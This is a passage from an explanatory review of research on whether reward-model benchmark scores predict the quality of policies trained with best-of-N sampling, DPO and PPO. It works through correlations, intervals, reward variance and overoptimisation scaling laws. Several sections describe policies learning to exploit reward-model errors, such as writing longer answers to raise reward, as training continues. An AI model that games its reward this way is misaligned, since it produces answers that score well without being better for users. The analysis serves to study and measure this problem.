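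A more recent study, *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), built a psychotherapy benchmark from 118 counselling cases of six sessions each. In every item, the answer labelled better is the counsellor's original reply, and the worse answers are replies that language models wrote with subtle faults, such as judging the client. For the downstream test, four small models each wrote 16 replies to new prompts, and the reward models chose among them. The outcome measure was BERTScore, which uses a language model's internal representations of words to measure how similar each chosen reply is to the counsellor's.

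The rank correlation between benchmark and outcome was 0.700 for PRMB and 0.633 for RewardBench 2. Zhou and colleagues do not give the number of reward models, but their p-values are consistent with nine, which is also the number of scalar reward models on their leaderboard. With nine models, the approximate intervals are 0.07 to 0.93 for PRMB and −0.05 to 0.91 for RewardBench 2. Swapping two neighbours in a benchmark's ranking can then move the correlation from 0.633 to 0.700, so the comparison gives almost no reason to prefer PRMB. Eight of the nine models come from two product lines, Skywork-Reward-V2 and InternLM2.

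The outcome measure is a bigger weakness. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore is a surface measure that doesn't fully capture whether a reply is good therapy. Like the benchmark, it also treats the counsellor's reply as the standard, so a reward model that merely favours counsellors' writing style could do well on both without being any better at recognising good counselling. The result therefore supports a claim about resemblance to counsellors' replies, but only weakly supports one about the quality of the help.

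### Choosing one of four and one of sixteen

Even the much larger RewardBench 2 experiment compares two very similar tasks, picking the right answer out of four and picking a good one out of sixteen. A simple model shows why the results should agree. Suppose that, among the answers to a prompt, a reward model's scores correlate at $\rho$ with true quality, and that scores and quality are jointly normal. Then

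$$\text{accuracy on pairs} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}, \qquad \text{gain from best-of-}N = \rho\, m_N,$$

where the gain is in standard deviations of quality above the average answer, and $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.77 for $N = 16$. A reward model with $\rho = 0.5$ gets 67% of pairs right and gains 0.88 standard deviations. With $\rho = 0.8$, the figures are 80% and 1.41.

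Both quantities rise with $\rho$. If each reward model has the same $\rho$ on the benchmark's answers as on the generator's, the two tests must rank the reward models in the same order, apart from noise. This doesn't depend on how a policy learns. The correlation of 0.87 is therefore evidence that the ability to recognise better answers carries over from one set of prompts and answers to another, which makes it closer to convergent than to predictive evidence.

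Benchmark accuracy and best-of-N quality can still disagree, because $\rho$ can change with the answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of generally good answers, written by Gemini 3 Flash, that differ mainly in whether they meet one user's particular wishes. Six scalar reward models then chose among 16 answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a far weaker model, and a larger language model graded the choices against the same user's wishes. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these grades was only 0.26. The reward model that came last on the benchmark (about 54% accuracy) came second in best-of-N. It may have been poor at telling two polished answers apart but still useful for picking the best of 16 weak ones.

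Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor, partly because two older personalised benchmarks reached a correlation of only 0.09. They also defend the rankings on the grounds that each accuracy was measured on roughly a thousand pairs per domain. That makes the six accuracies precise, but the correlation still has only six points and an interval from about −0.70 to 0.88. The study can't establish that the link is weak in general, but it does give a reason to credit Malik and colleagues for testing transfer properly. Their benchmark's prompts did not overlap with twenty widely used tests, and its answers came from many models, yet the correlation was high.

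### What this means for a trained policy

One reply to the complaint about similar tasks is that developers do use reward models for best-of-N sampling, where the model chooses among finished answers before the user sees one. Malik and colleagues measured exactly the outcome these developers care about. For them, 0.87 is a validity coefficient, and the similarity of the tasks is a good reason to expect benchmark scores to predict that outcome.

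It applies most directly when N, the number of answers the reward model chooses from, is near 16. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that each additional answer brings a smaller gain, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a common pattern in which performance eventually falls as N grows. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the method, explains that a larger N makes it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors. A benchmark with four answers per prompt may miss these errors if they are rare.

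This developer also needs a forecast less, because they can generate and grade one set of answers and reuse it to test every reward model. The benchmark is still useful for narrowing down a long list, but testing the remaining candidates directly takes little work. Developers need a forecast more before a training run, but best-of-N results are less direct evidence about training.

How direct the evidence is depends on the kind of training. In rejection sampling, which Meta used for Llama 3, the developer samples answers, keeps those with the highest reward scores and trains the policy on them. This uses the reward model in the same way as best-of-N sampling, at least in the first round, so a good best-of-N result is fairly strong evidence that the training data will be good. The same is true when the reward model labels answers for DPO, although it then also has to identify the poor answers.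 In both cases, the developer still has to test how training on those data affects the policy.

PPO can change the distribution of answers much more than best-of-N sampling can. Best-of-16 sampling makes any given answer at most 16 times as likely as before, a rise of 2.8 in log-probability. PPO is restrained only by the KL penalty, which sets no such limit, so it can learn to give answers that would almost never appear among 16 samples from the starting policy.

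The evidence on whether best-of-N results predict PPO results is mixed. Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by both, and the correlation between the two rankings, calculated from the published ranks, is 0.94. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for PPO, and the same calculation on those models' scores gives 0.85. Without the three models that scored lowest on the benchmark, the correlation is −0.54.

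## Do scores predict quality when a model is trained against the reward model?

Developers can use benchmark scores to avoid very bad reward models before a training run, but the scores are much less useful for choosing among decent ones. In one experiment, training against the highest-scoring reward model produced one of the worst policies.

Four experiments tested whether scores predict quality by training a policy against each of several reward models and measuring the results. Frick and colleagues, Malik and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues each ran one. The fourth is a simulation in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024).

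| Experiment | Reward models | Training method | Measure of final quality | Correlation with benchmark | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Votes by users | 0.77 (best of many) | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Gold reward | 0.61 (ranks) | −0.03 to 0.90 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine tests | 0.72 | 0.37 to 0.89 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | Grades for meeting a user's wishes | 0.37 (ranks) | −0.63 to 0.91 |

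The intervals were calculated with Fisher's method, which is only approximate for rank correlations, and the 0.72 was calculated from published scores. All four intervals are too wide to distinguish a moderate correlation from a strong one, and two include zero. At least three of the experiments used 8-billion-parameter policies from 2024, and none used GRPO, the newer alternative to PPO.

### Training on answers written in advance

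Frick and colleagues chose nine popular reward models with high scores on RewardBench and used each one to label DPO training data for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. Llama generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored all of them. The highest-scoring answer became the better answer in a training pair, and the worse answer came from a random position in that reward model's ranking. This position was the same for all nine reward models on any given prompt, so the training sets differed only because the reward models ranked the answers differently.

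For six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine policies with one another and with three unmodified Llama models. They saw the models' names only after voting. Frick and colleagues converted the 12,190 votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model.

| Reward model | Accuracy on PPE's human votes | Rating of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
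| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 60.6% | 1189 |
| *None (the starting model)* | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |

Four of the nine policies failed to beat the model they started from. Each rating has a 95% interval of about ten points on either side, so those four may be no better or worse than before. The best policy led the starting model by 38 points, which means it would win about 55% of votes against that model. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for the length and formatting of answers, only the bottom three policies changed order, so the successful policies did not win merely by writing longer or more heavily formatted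 answers.

Accuracy on the human votes predicted these ratings better than any other measure Frick and colleagues tried, with a reported correlation of 0.77. That figure is probably too high, because they had many correlations to choose from. They tried seven measures on seven groups of prompts in the human half of PPE and five measures on five tests in the other half, for a total of 74 correlations with the same nine ratings. With nine reward models, a measure unrelated to the ratings would have about a 0.8% chance of reaching 0.77. If all 74 measures were unrelated to the ratings and to one another, there would be about a 43% chance that at least one would reach it. The real measures overlap a lot, which lowers that chance, but the best of many correlations still tends to be higher than the true one.

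Frick and colleagues got as high as 0.80 by scoring each reward model on its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak. This is plausible, but they found the pattern in the same nine ratings, so it needs testing on new reward models.

Overall accuracy on the human votes has a correlation of 0.71 with the policies' ratings, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.93, calculated from the published tables. It correctly orders 27 of the 35 pairs of reward models whose policies had different ratings. Much of the correlation comes from the two Athene models, which rank first and second on both accuracy and policy rating. Without them, the correlation is 0.28. Four of PPE's nine authors also worked on Athene.

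Some of the benchmark's errors would have led to a poor choice of reward model. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the third-highest accuracy, but the policy trained against it was no better than the starting model. The OffsetBias model was slightly less accurate than a rule that always prefers the longer answer (59.8%), yet the policy trained against it was the fourth best. Still, the benchmark predicted policy quality better than reward model size did. The policy trained against the largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, was rated lowest, and InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model did much better than its 20-billion-parameter one.

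Noise in the votes can't explain much of this. Judging by the published intervals, it accounts for only about 7% of the variance in the nine ratings, so their reliability is roughly 0.93. However, Frick and colleagues trained only one policy per reward model, so the 0.93 doesn't account for any variation between training runs with different random seeds.

They also found that scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. This could be partly because they had picked the nine reward models from its high scorers, which restricted the range of scores.

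This experiment is better evidence about DPO than about reinforcement learning because, as in best-of-N sampling, the starting model wrote all the answers before the reward models judged them. Even so, the nine reward models' average best-of-N scores on PPE's automatically checked prompts correlate at only 0.59 with the final ratings, again calculated from the published tables. One possible reason is that those scores measure correctness, while visitors to Chatbot Arena could vote for whatever they liked. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model and leave that question to future work.

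### Training with PPO when the true reward is known

Wen and colleagues treated one reward model, the gold reward, as the truth to remove uncertainty about final quality. They used PPO to train policies against other reward models, called proxies, and scored the policies' answers with the gold reward.

To get reward models of varying quality, they trained ten from Llama 3 8B Instruct on about 105,000 preference pairs, swapping the better and worse answers in a different share of the pairs for each model. Each served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. A proxy's accuracy was how often it agreed with the gold reward on the answer pairs in RewardBench.

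The outcome they wanted to predict is called policy regret, which measures how much a developer loses by training on the proxy instead of the truth. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average gold reward of a policy's answers. Among all policies within a given KL divergence of the starting policy, let $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest values of $J$. Then

$$\text{regret} = \frac{J_{\max} - J(\pi)}{J_{\max} - J_{\min}}.$$

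A regret of 0 means that the policy is as good as possible at that distance from the start, and a regret of 1 means that it is as bad as possible. Nobody can find the best and worst policies in practice, so Wen and colleagues substitute a quantity they can compute, the normalised drop ratio:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy trained on the proxy, and $\pi^*$ is a policy trained on the gold reward itself with the same settings. As an invented example, suppose the starting policy earns an average gold reward of 1.0, training on the gold reward raises this to 3.0, and training on the proxy raises it to 2.2. The ratio is $1.2/2.0 = 0.6$, so training on the proxy achieved 60% of the improvement that training on the gold reward did. Despite the name, a higher ratio means a smaller loss. A negative ratio means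 that training on the proxy made the policy worse.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues expected that accuracy would predict best-of-N results better, because that method stays closer to the starting policy's answers. They also found that policies trained against proxies with similar accuracy could differ quite a lot in quality.

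A developer who picks the most accurate proxy cares mainly about how that proxy's policy ranks. Wen and colleagues measured this with the mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score of 1 if the chosen policy is the best of the nine, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on. It was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.31 for choosing at random. Choosing by accuracy was therefore clearly better than chance, but the most accurate proxy often failed to produce the best policy.

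The 90 combinations are not independent, because they come from only ten reward models and ten PPO policies. Each policy appears in nine combinations, scored by a different gold reward each time. The accuracies also repeat, because reward model A agrees with B exactly as often as B agrees with A, so there are only 45 different measurements of agreement. If one policy came out badly by chance, most of the gold rewards would probably score it low, and that one accident would affect nine data points. Treating the combinations as independent would give the PPO correlation an interval of 0.46 to 0.73. Treating the ten reward models as the sample gives −0.03 to 0.90, which is probably closer to the real uncertainty.

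The paper's appendix, where Wen and colleagues varied the KL penalty, adds to that uncertainty. The main experiment used no penalty and found a rank correlation of 0.61. For the same setting and the same reward models, the appendix reports 0.48, with no explanation for the difference. With penalties of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, the correlations were 0.50, 0.67 and 0.63. Wen and colleagues suggest that a moderate penalty makes PPO more stable and its results easier to predict. They may be right, but the unexplained gap of 0.13 between the two no-penalty results makes it hard to be confident about the rise from 0.48 to 0.67.

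In these runs, as the penalty rose from 0 to 0.10, accuracy became better at ordering the proxies overall but worse at identifying the best one. The mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 to 0.38, not far above the 0.31 expected from choosing at random. The correlation alone does not show this decline.

The simulation also tested ways to make a benchmark more relevant, such as using answers from the policy that the developer plans to train. When Wen and colleagues built test sets from answers by Llama 3 8B Instruct, their starting policy, the PPO correlation rose only from 0.61 to 0.65. This increase is smaller than the variation they saw between test sets built in the same way.

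The quality of the answers mattered more than which model wrote them. Accuracy predicted PPO results best when the better answer in each pair ranked near the top by gold reward and the worse one ranked in the middle. For best-of-N, it predicted results best when the better answer ranked in the middle and the worse one near the bottom. Wen and colleagues think PPO pushes the policy towards highly ranked answers, so the reward model needs to score those accurately.

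Testing reward models on the same subject as the prompts improved predictions for best-of-N sampling, but not reliably for PPO. Accuracy on mathematics items correlated at 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics prompts, but at only 0.15 with PPO results on them. Accuracy on safety items predicted the PPO results on mathematics better, at 0.31, but still poorly. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO because the policy trains on all of them together. If so, the advice to look at the most relevant domain score may not carry over from best-of-N sampling to training.

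Benchmark scores can also be less predictive when the benchmark's prompts differ from those used in training. As Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o reword more of the benchmark's prompts, the rank correlation with PPO results kept falling, even when the meaning stayed the same. The correlation with best-of-N results was less sensitive to rewording. The main result of 0.61 comes from favourable conditions, because most developers can't use a benchmark with the same prompts as their training run.

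The reward models were also easier to compare than those on a real leaderboard. All ten shared a base model and differed only in how many labels Wen and colleagues had swapped at random. Reward models from different developers differ in their data, design and tendencies, so two with equal accuracy can make different mistakes. In another best-of-N test, the correlation was much lower for reward models trained on different portions of the data than for reward models of different sizes trained on the same data.

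### Low scores, high scores and a plateau

Malik and colleagues used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT against each of 17 reward models, which covered a much wider range of benchmark scores. They measured each trained policy by its average result on nine ordinary tests instead of by a gold reward. The starting policy averaged 54.1. For comparison, Tulu 3 8B DPO, which started from the same policy and trained directly on one of the preference collections used for the reward models, averaged 60.3.

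Among the 17 reward models, the "matched" ones are those that started from a Tulu 3 model, as the policy did, and whose training data included the preference collection that the PPO prompts came from.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, middling to good scores | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Matched, low scores | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
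| Different training prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Different base model | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Low benchmark scores were useful for predicting poor training results. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained some very bad reward models on reversed preferences. The worst, which scored 6.1 on the benchmark, lowered the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0. A reward model that scored 21.9 left it almost unchanged at 54.2, and one that scored 42.0 raised it to 56.4.

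Among the nine better-matched reward models, however, a higher score brought no visible benefit. Their benchmark scores span 19 points, but their policies' averages span only 1.2. The best policy overall, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored 55.6, the second-lowest score in the group. The policy trained with the reward model that scored 68.7 averaged 59.8. Malik and colleagues say this agrees with a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues, who found that reward models with different accuracies did similarly well under PPO.

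Even the difference of 1.2 points may be mostly noise. Malik and colleagues list two reward models with the same base model, data, learning rate and number of passes that trained policies 0.8 points apart. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with identical listed settings trained policies 1.3 points apart. If reward models trained with the same settings can produce policies that differ this much, the order of the nine on the plateau means little.

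The overall correlation of 0.72 across all 17 reward models hides this pattern. The rank correlation is only about −0.04. The ordinary correlation is high mainly because of the one reward model that scored 6.1 and badly damaged its policy. The rank correlation counts that model only as last place, and among the other 16, the benchmark's order is almost unrelated to the order of the policies.

Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for successful training. Their matched reward models fit the first part of this claim, since none with a score below 49.8 trained a policy as good as those on the plateau. But the evidence for a threshold is weak because it rests on only three low-scoring reward models. No reward model scored between 42.0 and 49.8, so we don't know where the plateau begins. It would probably begin at a different score for another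 policy or set of tests.

A low score on the personalised benchmark of Ma and colleagues did not always predict a poor result. The reward model that scored lowest on the benchmark came second of six in best-of-N sampling. It must also have finished in the top three under PPO, because the best-of-N and PPO rankings differ only by a swap of two adjacent models. A developer who used the benchmark to discard weak candidates would have discarded this model first. The benchmark's rank correlation with the PPO results, 0.37, is as inconclusive as its correlation with the best-of-N results, since both are based on the same six reward models.

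The plateau that Malik and colleagues found has at least two possible explanations besides the reward models being equally good. The policy may have learned all it could from these prompts, or the nine tests may have been unable to detect further improvement. The plateau is close to Tulu 3 8B DPO's score of 60.3, as one would expect if both methods faced the same limit. Wen and colleagues' gold reward has no maximum score, so it could reveal differences that tests with right and wrong answers miss.

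The other explanation is the way Malik and colleagues chose the results to report. For each reward model, they took the best intermediate checkpoint from runs with various settings. If a policy reached 60 and then got worse as it learned to exploit the reward model, it would still count as a 60. Two reward models could have the same reported result even if policies could train against one for much longer before getting worse. This procedure is reasonable for a developer who tests checkpoints throughout training, but it could hide differences that matter to one who can't test as often.

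### Matching the reward model to the policy

The highest-scoring reward models in the experiment by Malik and colleagues did worse than the plateau because they started from a different base model than the policy. The published results allow a fairly clean comparison of three reward models with the same training data, learning rate and number of passes. One started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, as the policy did, and the other two started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

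| Base of the reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored higher on the benchmark than the reward model that shared the policy's base, and they were better at choosing among 16 finished answers. But PPO with them produced policies that were about 5 and 6 points worse. The higher-scoring of the two improved the starting policy by only 0.4 points, while the reward model with the shared base improved it by 6.3. A developer who relied on the leaderboard or a best-of-N test would have chosen the wrong reward model for PPO.

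Both base models come from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in how Meta and Ai2 trained them afterwards, so a reward model and a policy can share an original pretrained model and still be mismatched. Malik and colleagues repeated the PPO runs for the mismatched reward models with a smaller KL penalty, 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and the gap remained.

A mismatch in training prompts seems to matter less. One reward model built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, but trained only on the 80,000 existing pairs, produced a policy that averaged 58.5. Two others with the same base and settings produced policies that averaged 59.5 and 60.3. They were trained on the GPT-4o-labelled pairs, whose prompts were also used in the PPO run. The gap of 1.0 to 1.8 points is in the direction that Malik and colleagues describe, but it isn't much larger than the differences between reward models with identical recipes. A second reward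 model trained only on the existing pairs did worse, at 57.0, which makes a real effect more likely.

Switching to another benchmark would not have helped. The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored higher than any of the other 14 on RewardBench, RM-Bench and the correctness half of PPE. These benchmarks test a reward model independently of the policy it will train, so they can't detect a problem that depends on the combination of the two.

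Malik and colleagues tested only reward models that use the same tokenizer as the policy, and so break text into the same units, because mixing tokenizers makes PPO harder to implement. Their results therefore don't show what would happen with a reward model from an entirely different family. Neither does the simulation by Wen and colleagues, in which the policy and all ten reward models started from the same model. That shared starting point may have made accuracy look more useful than it would be to a developer who downloads someone else's reward model.

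The DPO results from Frick and colleagues don't fit a simple rule that reward models work better when they share the policy's lineage. InternLM2-7B-Reward comes from a different family than the policy, yet the policy trained with it ranked third of nine. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B shares the policy's Llama 3.1 lineage, but the policy trained with it didn't improve. With only one policy per reward model, other differences between these two reward models could easily outweigh lineage. Lineage may also matter less for DPO, because the reward model only ranks answers the policy wrote before training, not those it writes during training.

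## Why can two equally accurate reward models train models of different quality?

Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are, and a mistake about the best answer lowers it as much as a mistake about two poor ones. It also can't cover answers that the policy only starts to produce during training.

### Scores in the right order can be too close together

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that a reward model with perfect accuracy can still train a policy very slowly. The cause is low reward variance, which means that the answers the policy is likely to write all get similar scores. For a prompt $x$, reward variance is

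$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))^2\big],$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's answers to that prompt.

Suppose a policy has three possible answers to a prompt, and reward models A and B both rank them correctly:

| Answer | Probability | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Middling | 0.49 | 1 | 0.05 |
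| Good | 0.01 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Reward models A and B are both 100% accurate, and their scores cover the same range. But the reward variance is 0.251 for A and 0.012 for B, because B gives nearly the same score to the two answers that make up 99% of the policy's output.

In a simple case, each answer has its own parameter that controls its probability. A training step then changes the parameter for answer $i$ in proportion to $\pi_i(r_i - \bar r)$, the answer's probability times the gap between its score and the average score. With A, this product is −0.25 for the bad answer and 0.24 for the middling one. With B, the two products are −0.018 and 0.007. B scores the good answer far above average, but the policy writes it so rarely that its product is only 0.011. If the true values of the bad, middling and good answers are 0, 0.5 and 1, quality at first rises about 19 times faster with A.

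B would still do better in a long enough run. With a KL penalty of $\beta$, the best possible policy is found by multiplying each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If $\beta$ is 0.05, that policy gives the good answer 13% of the time with A and almost always with B. So low reward variance slows training but doesn't necessarily make the final policy worse. Speed matters because, as Razin and colleagues note, developers usually stop after a few passes over the prompts to avoid overoptimisation.

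Razin and colleagues prove a general lower bound on training time. Let $v$ be the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise expected true reward by a given amount is at least a constant times $v^{-1/3}$, so an eightfold drop in variance doubles the minimum. Training that starts slowly could speed up later, so they also show that low variance prevents the gradient, which sets the speed of training, from growing quickly.

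For any starting policy, there is provably a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one that trains it quickly. The inaccurate one only has to score one good answer far above the others, and can rank the others wrongly. The proofs assume exact gradients, very small training steps and a separate parameter for each answer, none of which holds in real training. They show that such reward models can exist, but not how often developers will come across them.

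Reward variance also depends on the policy. If a stronger policy gives the bad, middling and good answers with probabilities 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40, the variance is 0.27 for A and 0.28 for B, and quality at first rises equally fast with both. So a single ranking of reward models may not suit every policy. This could partly explain why lineage mattered in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, although that experiment wasn't designed to test that explanation.

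Best-of-N sampling is unaffected because it uses only the order of the scores, so A and B would always pick the same answer. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling. This is one reason to expect accuracy to predict best-of-N results better than PPO results.

### Testing the effect of reward variance

To test their theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixes of answers from the policy and answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the gold reward's scores without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy but low variance. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against each reward model three times. They used RLOO, a reinforcement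 learning method that needs less computing power than PPO.

The sixth reward model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one of the less accurate reward models worked better than training on the gold reward. That advantage didn't last, because with longer training against such a reward model, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

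Across the six reward models, the increase in gold reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. With only six points, the 95% intervals are 0.07 to 0.98 and −0.89 to 0.69. The negative correlation for accuracy also depends on the artificial sixth model. Among the other five, reward variance and accuracy on the policy's answers have a correlation of 0.999 (calculated from the published values), so the experiment can't separate their effects.

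The accuracy ranking of those five reward models depended heavily on which answers Razin and colleagues used to measure it. The reward model with the highest variance was the most accurate on the policy's own answers (66.0%) but the least accurate on UltraFeedback's (63.0%). The one with the lowest variance was the least accurate on the policy's answers (58.7%) but the most accurate on UltraFeedback's (76.2%). A benchmark built from other models' answers could therefore have ranked the wrong reward model highest.

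High variance is not enough either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model differed from one policy to another. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score, had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest increase in its own scores but not in the gold reward, because it ranked too many pairs of responses incorrectly.

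The training method can also reduce the problem. GRPO usually divides the scores in each group of answers by their standard deviation, so reward models A and B would give the policy the same signal in a group that contains only bad and middling answers. About 85% of groups of 16 answers from the weaker policy would contain no good answer. Razin and colleagues say that their theory's implications also apply to GRPO, but they tested this with the public reward models, which differed in both accuracy and variance.

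### Do moderately accurate reward models train better policies?

An earlier experiment seemed to show that very high accuracy can be a disadvantage. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train three sizes of T5, a much older family of language models than those in the other experiments, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored the answers' relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers trained these reward models for anywhere from 2 to 5,730 steps to get a range of accuracies for each task. They report that, for all three sizes of T5, the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models.

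Reward variance could explain part of this. For relevance and completeness, the reward model that trained the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one, but for factuality it gave less variable rewards. The researchers measured how rewards varied over the course of training, not how scores varied among answers to one prompt. They attribute the result to overfitting, arguing that highly accurate reward models lead the policy to learn patterns that don't generalise.

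The measure of final quality is a bigger problem. Chen, Zhu and colleagues judged the policies with three further reward models, which were barely more accurate than the best ones they were testing:

| Task | Accuracy of the reward models tested | Accuracy of the final judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

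A judge that is wrong on more than a fifth of its test items may miss real differences between policies. Chance also favours moderately accurate reward models when only the best result is picked. If 20 reward models trained equally good policies and the policies' scores were noisy, the most accurate reward model would produce the top-scoring policy only one time in 20. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that the most accurate reward model needn't train the best policy, but little evidence that developers should aim for moderate accuracy.

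### What accuracy would mean if errors were random

Wen and colleagues worked out how accuracy would relate to training results if a reward model's only fault were random error. They assume that the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, $r = r^* + z$, and that both parts are normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma^2$. The correlation between the score and the true reward is then $\rho = \sigma_r/\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}$. If a developer selects answers that score one point higher, their true reward is on average higher by

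$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2} = \rho^2.$$

This is the share of the apparent gain that is real.

Wen and colleagues calculated the relationship between this share and accuracy numerically. But the formula given earlier for accuracy on pairs, $a = \tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, leads to an exact answer:

$$\rho^2 = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac{1}{2})\big).$$

The table gives values calculated from this formula. The middle column is $\rho$, which is also the best-of-N gain as a share of the gain from a perfect reward model with the same N.

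| Accuracy on pairs | Gain compared with a perfect reward model | Share of the apparent gain that is real |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 |

In this model, two equally accurate reward models have the same $\rho$ and give the same results, and true quality never falls as the score rises, although it rises more slowly. Neither is reliably true in practice. Wen and colleagues found outliers when they compared their best-of-N results with the predicted curve. With one gold reward, quality barely fell as N increased, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, even though some proxies in the two cases had similar accuracy.

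One possible reason is that some errors matter more than others. Suppose 100 answers to a prompt have a true order from best to worst. Reward model C orders 99 of them correctly but gives the worst answer the highest score. This puts 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs in the wrong order, for an accuracy of 98%. Reward model D reverses the order within each successive group of three among the best 99 answers and gets the rest of the order right. It also gets 99 pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 98% too. If a developer picks the highest-scoring answer of the 100, they get the worst answer with C and the third best with D.

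C's error would be hard to notice if the developer chose from fewer answers. A random four of the 100 would include the overrated one only 4% of the time.

Errors can also follow a pattern, which matters more during training. If a reward model overrates one answer to one prompt, the policy learns little that applies to other prompts. But if it overrates long answers in general, the policy can get a higher reward on every prompt by writing longer answers. A reward model with scattered errors and one with a consistent bias may be equally accurate on a benchmark, but PPO will probably exploit the consistent bias much more.

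### Quality can fall as training continues

A reward model that does well on all of a benchmark's answers may still fail on answers the policy writes later. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward, as the measure of true quality. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these pairs. They used the proxies for best-of-N sampling and PPO with a GPT-3 policy of 1.2 billion parameters.

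They measured the distance from the starting policy as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$. The gain in gold reward closely followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. This $\beta$ is not the KL penalty. Quality rises faster when $\alpha$ is larger and starts to fall sooner when $\beta$ is larger. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000.

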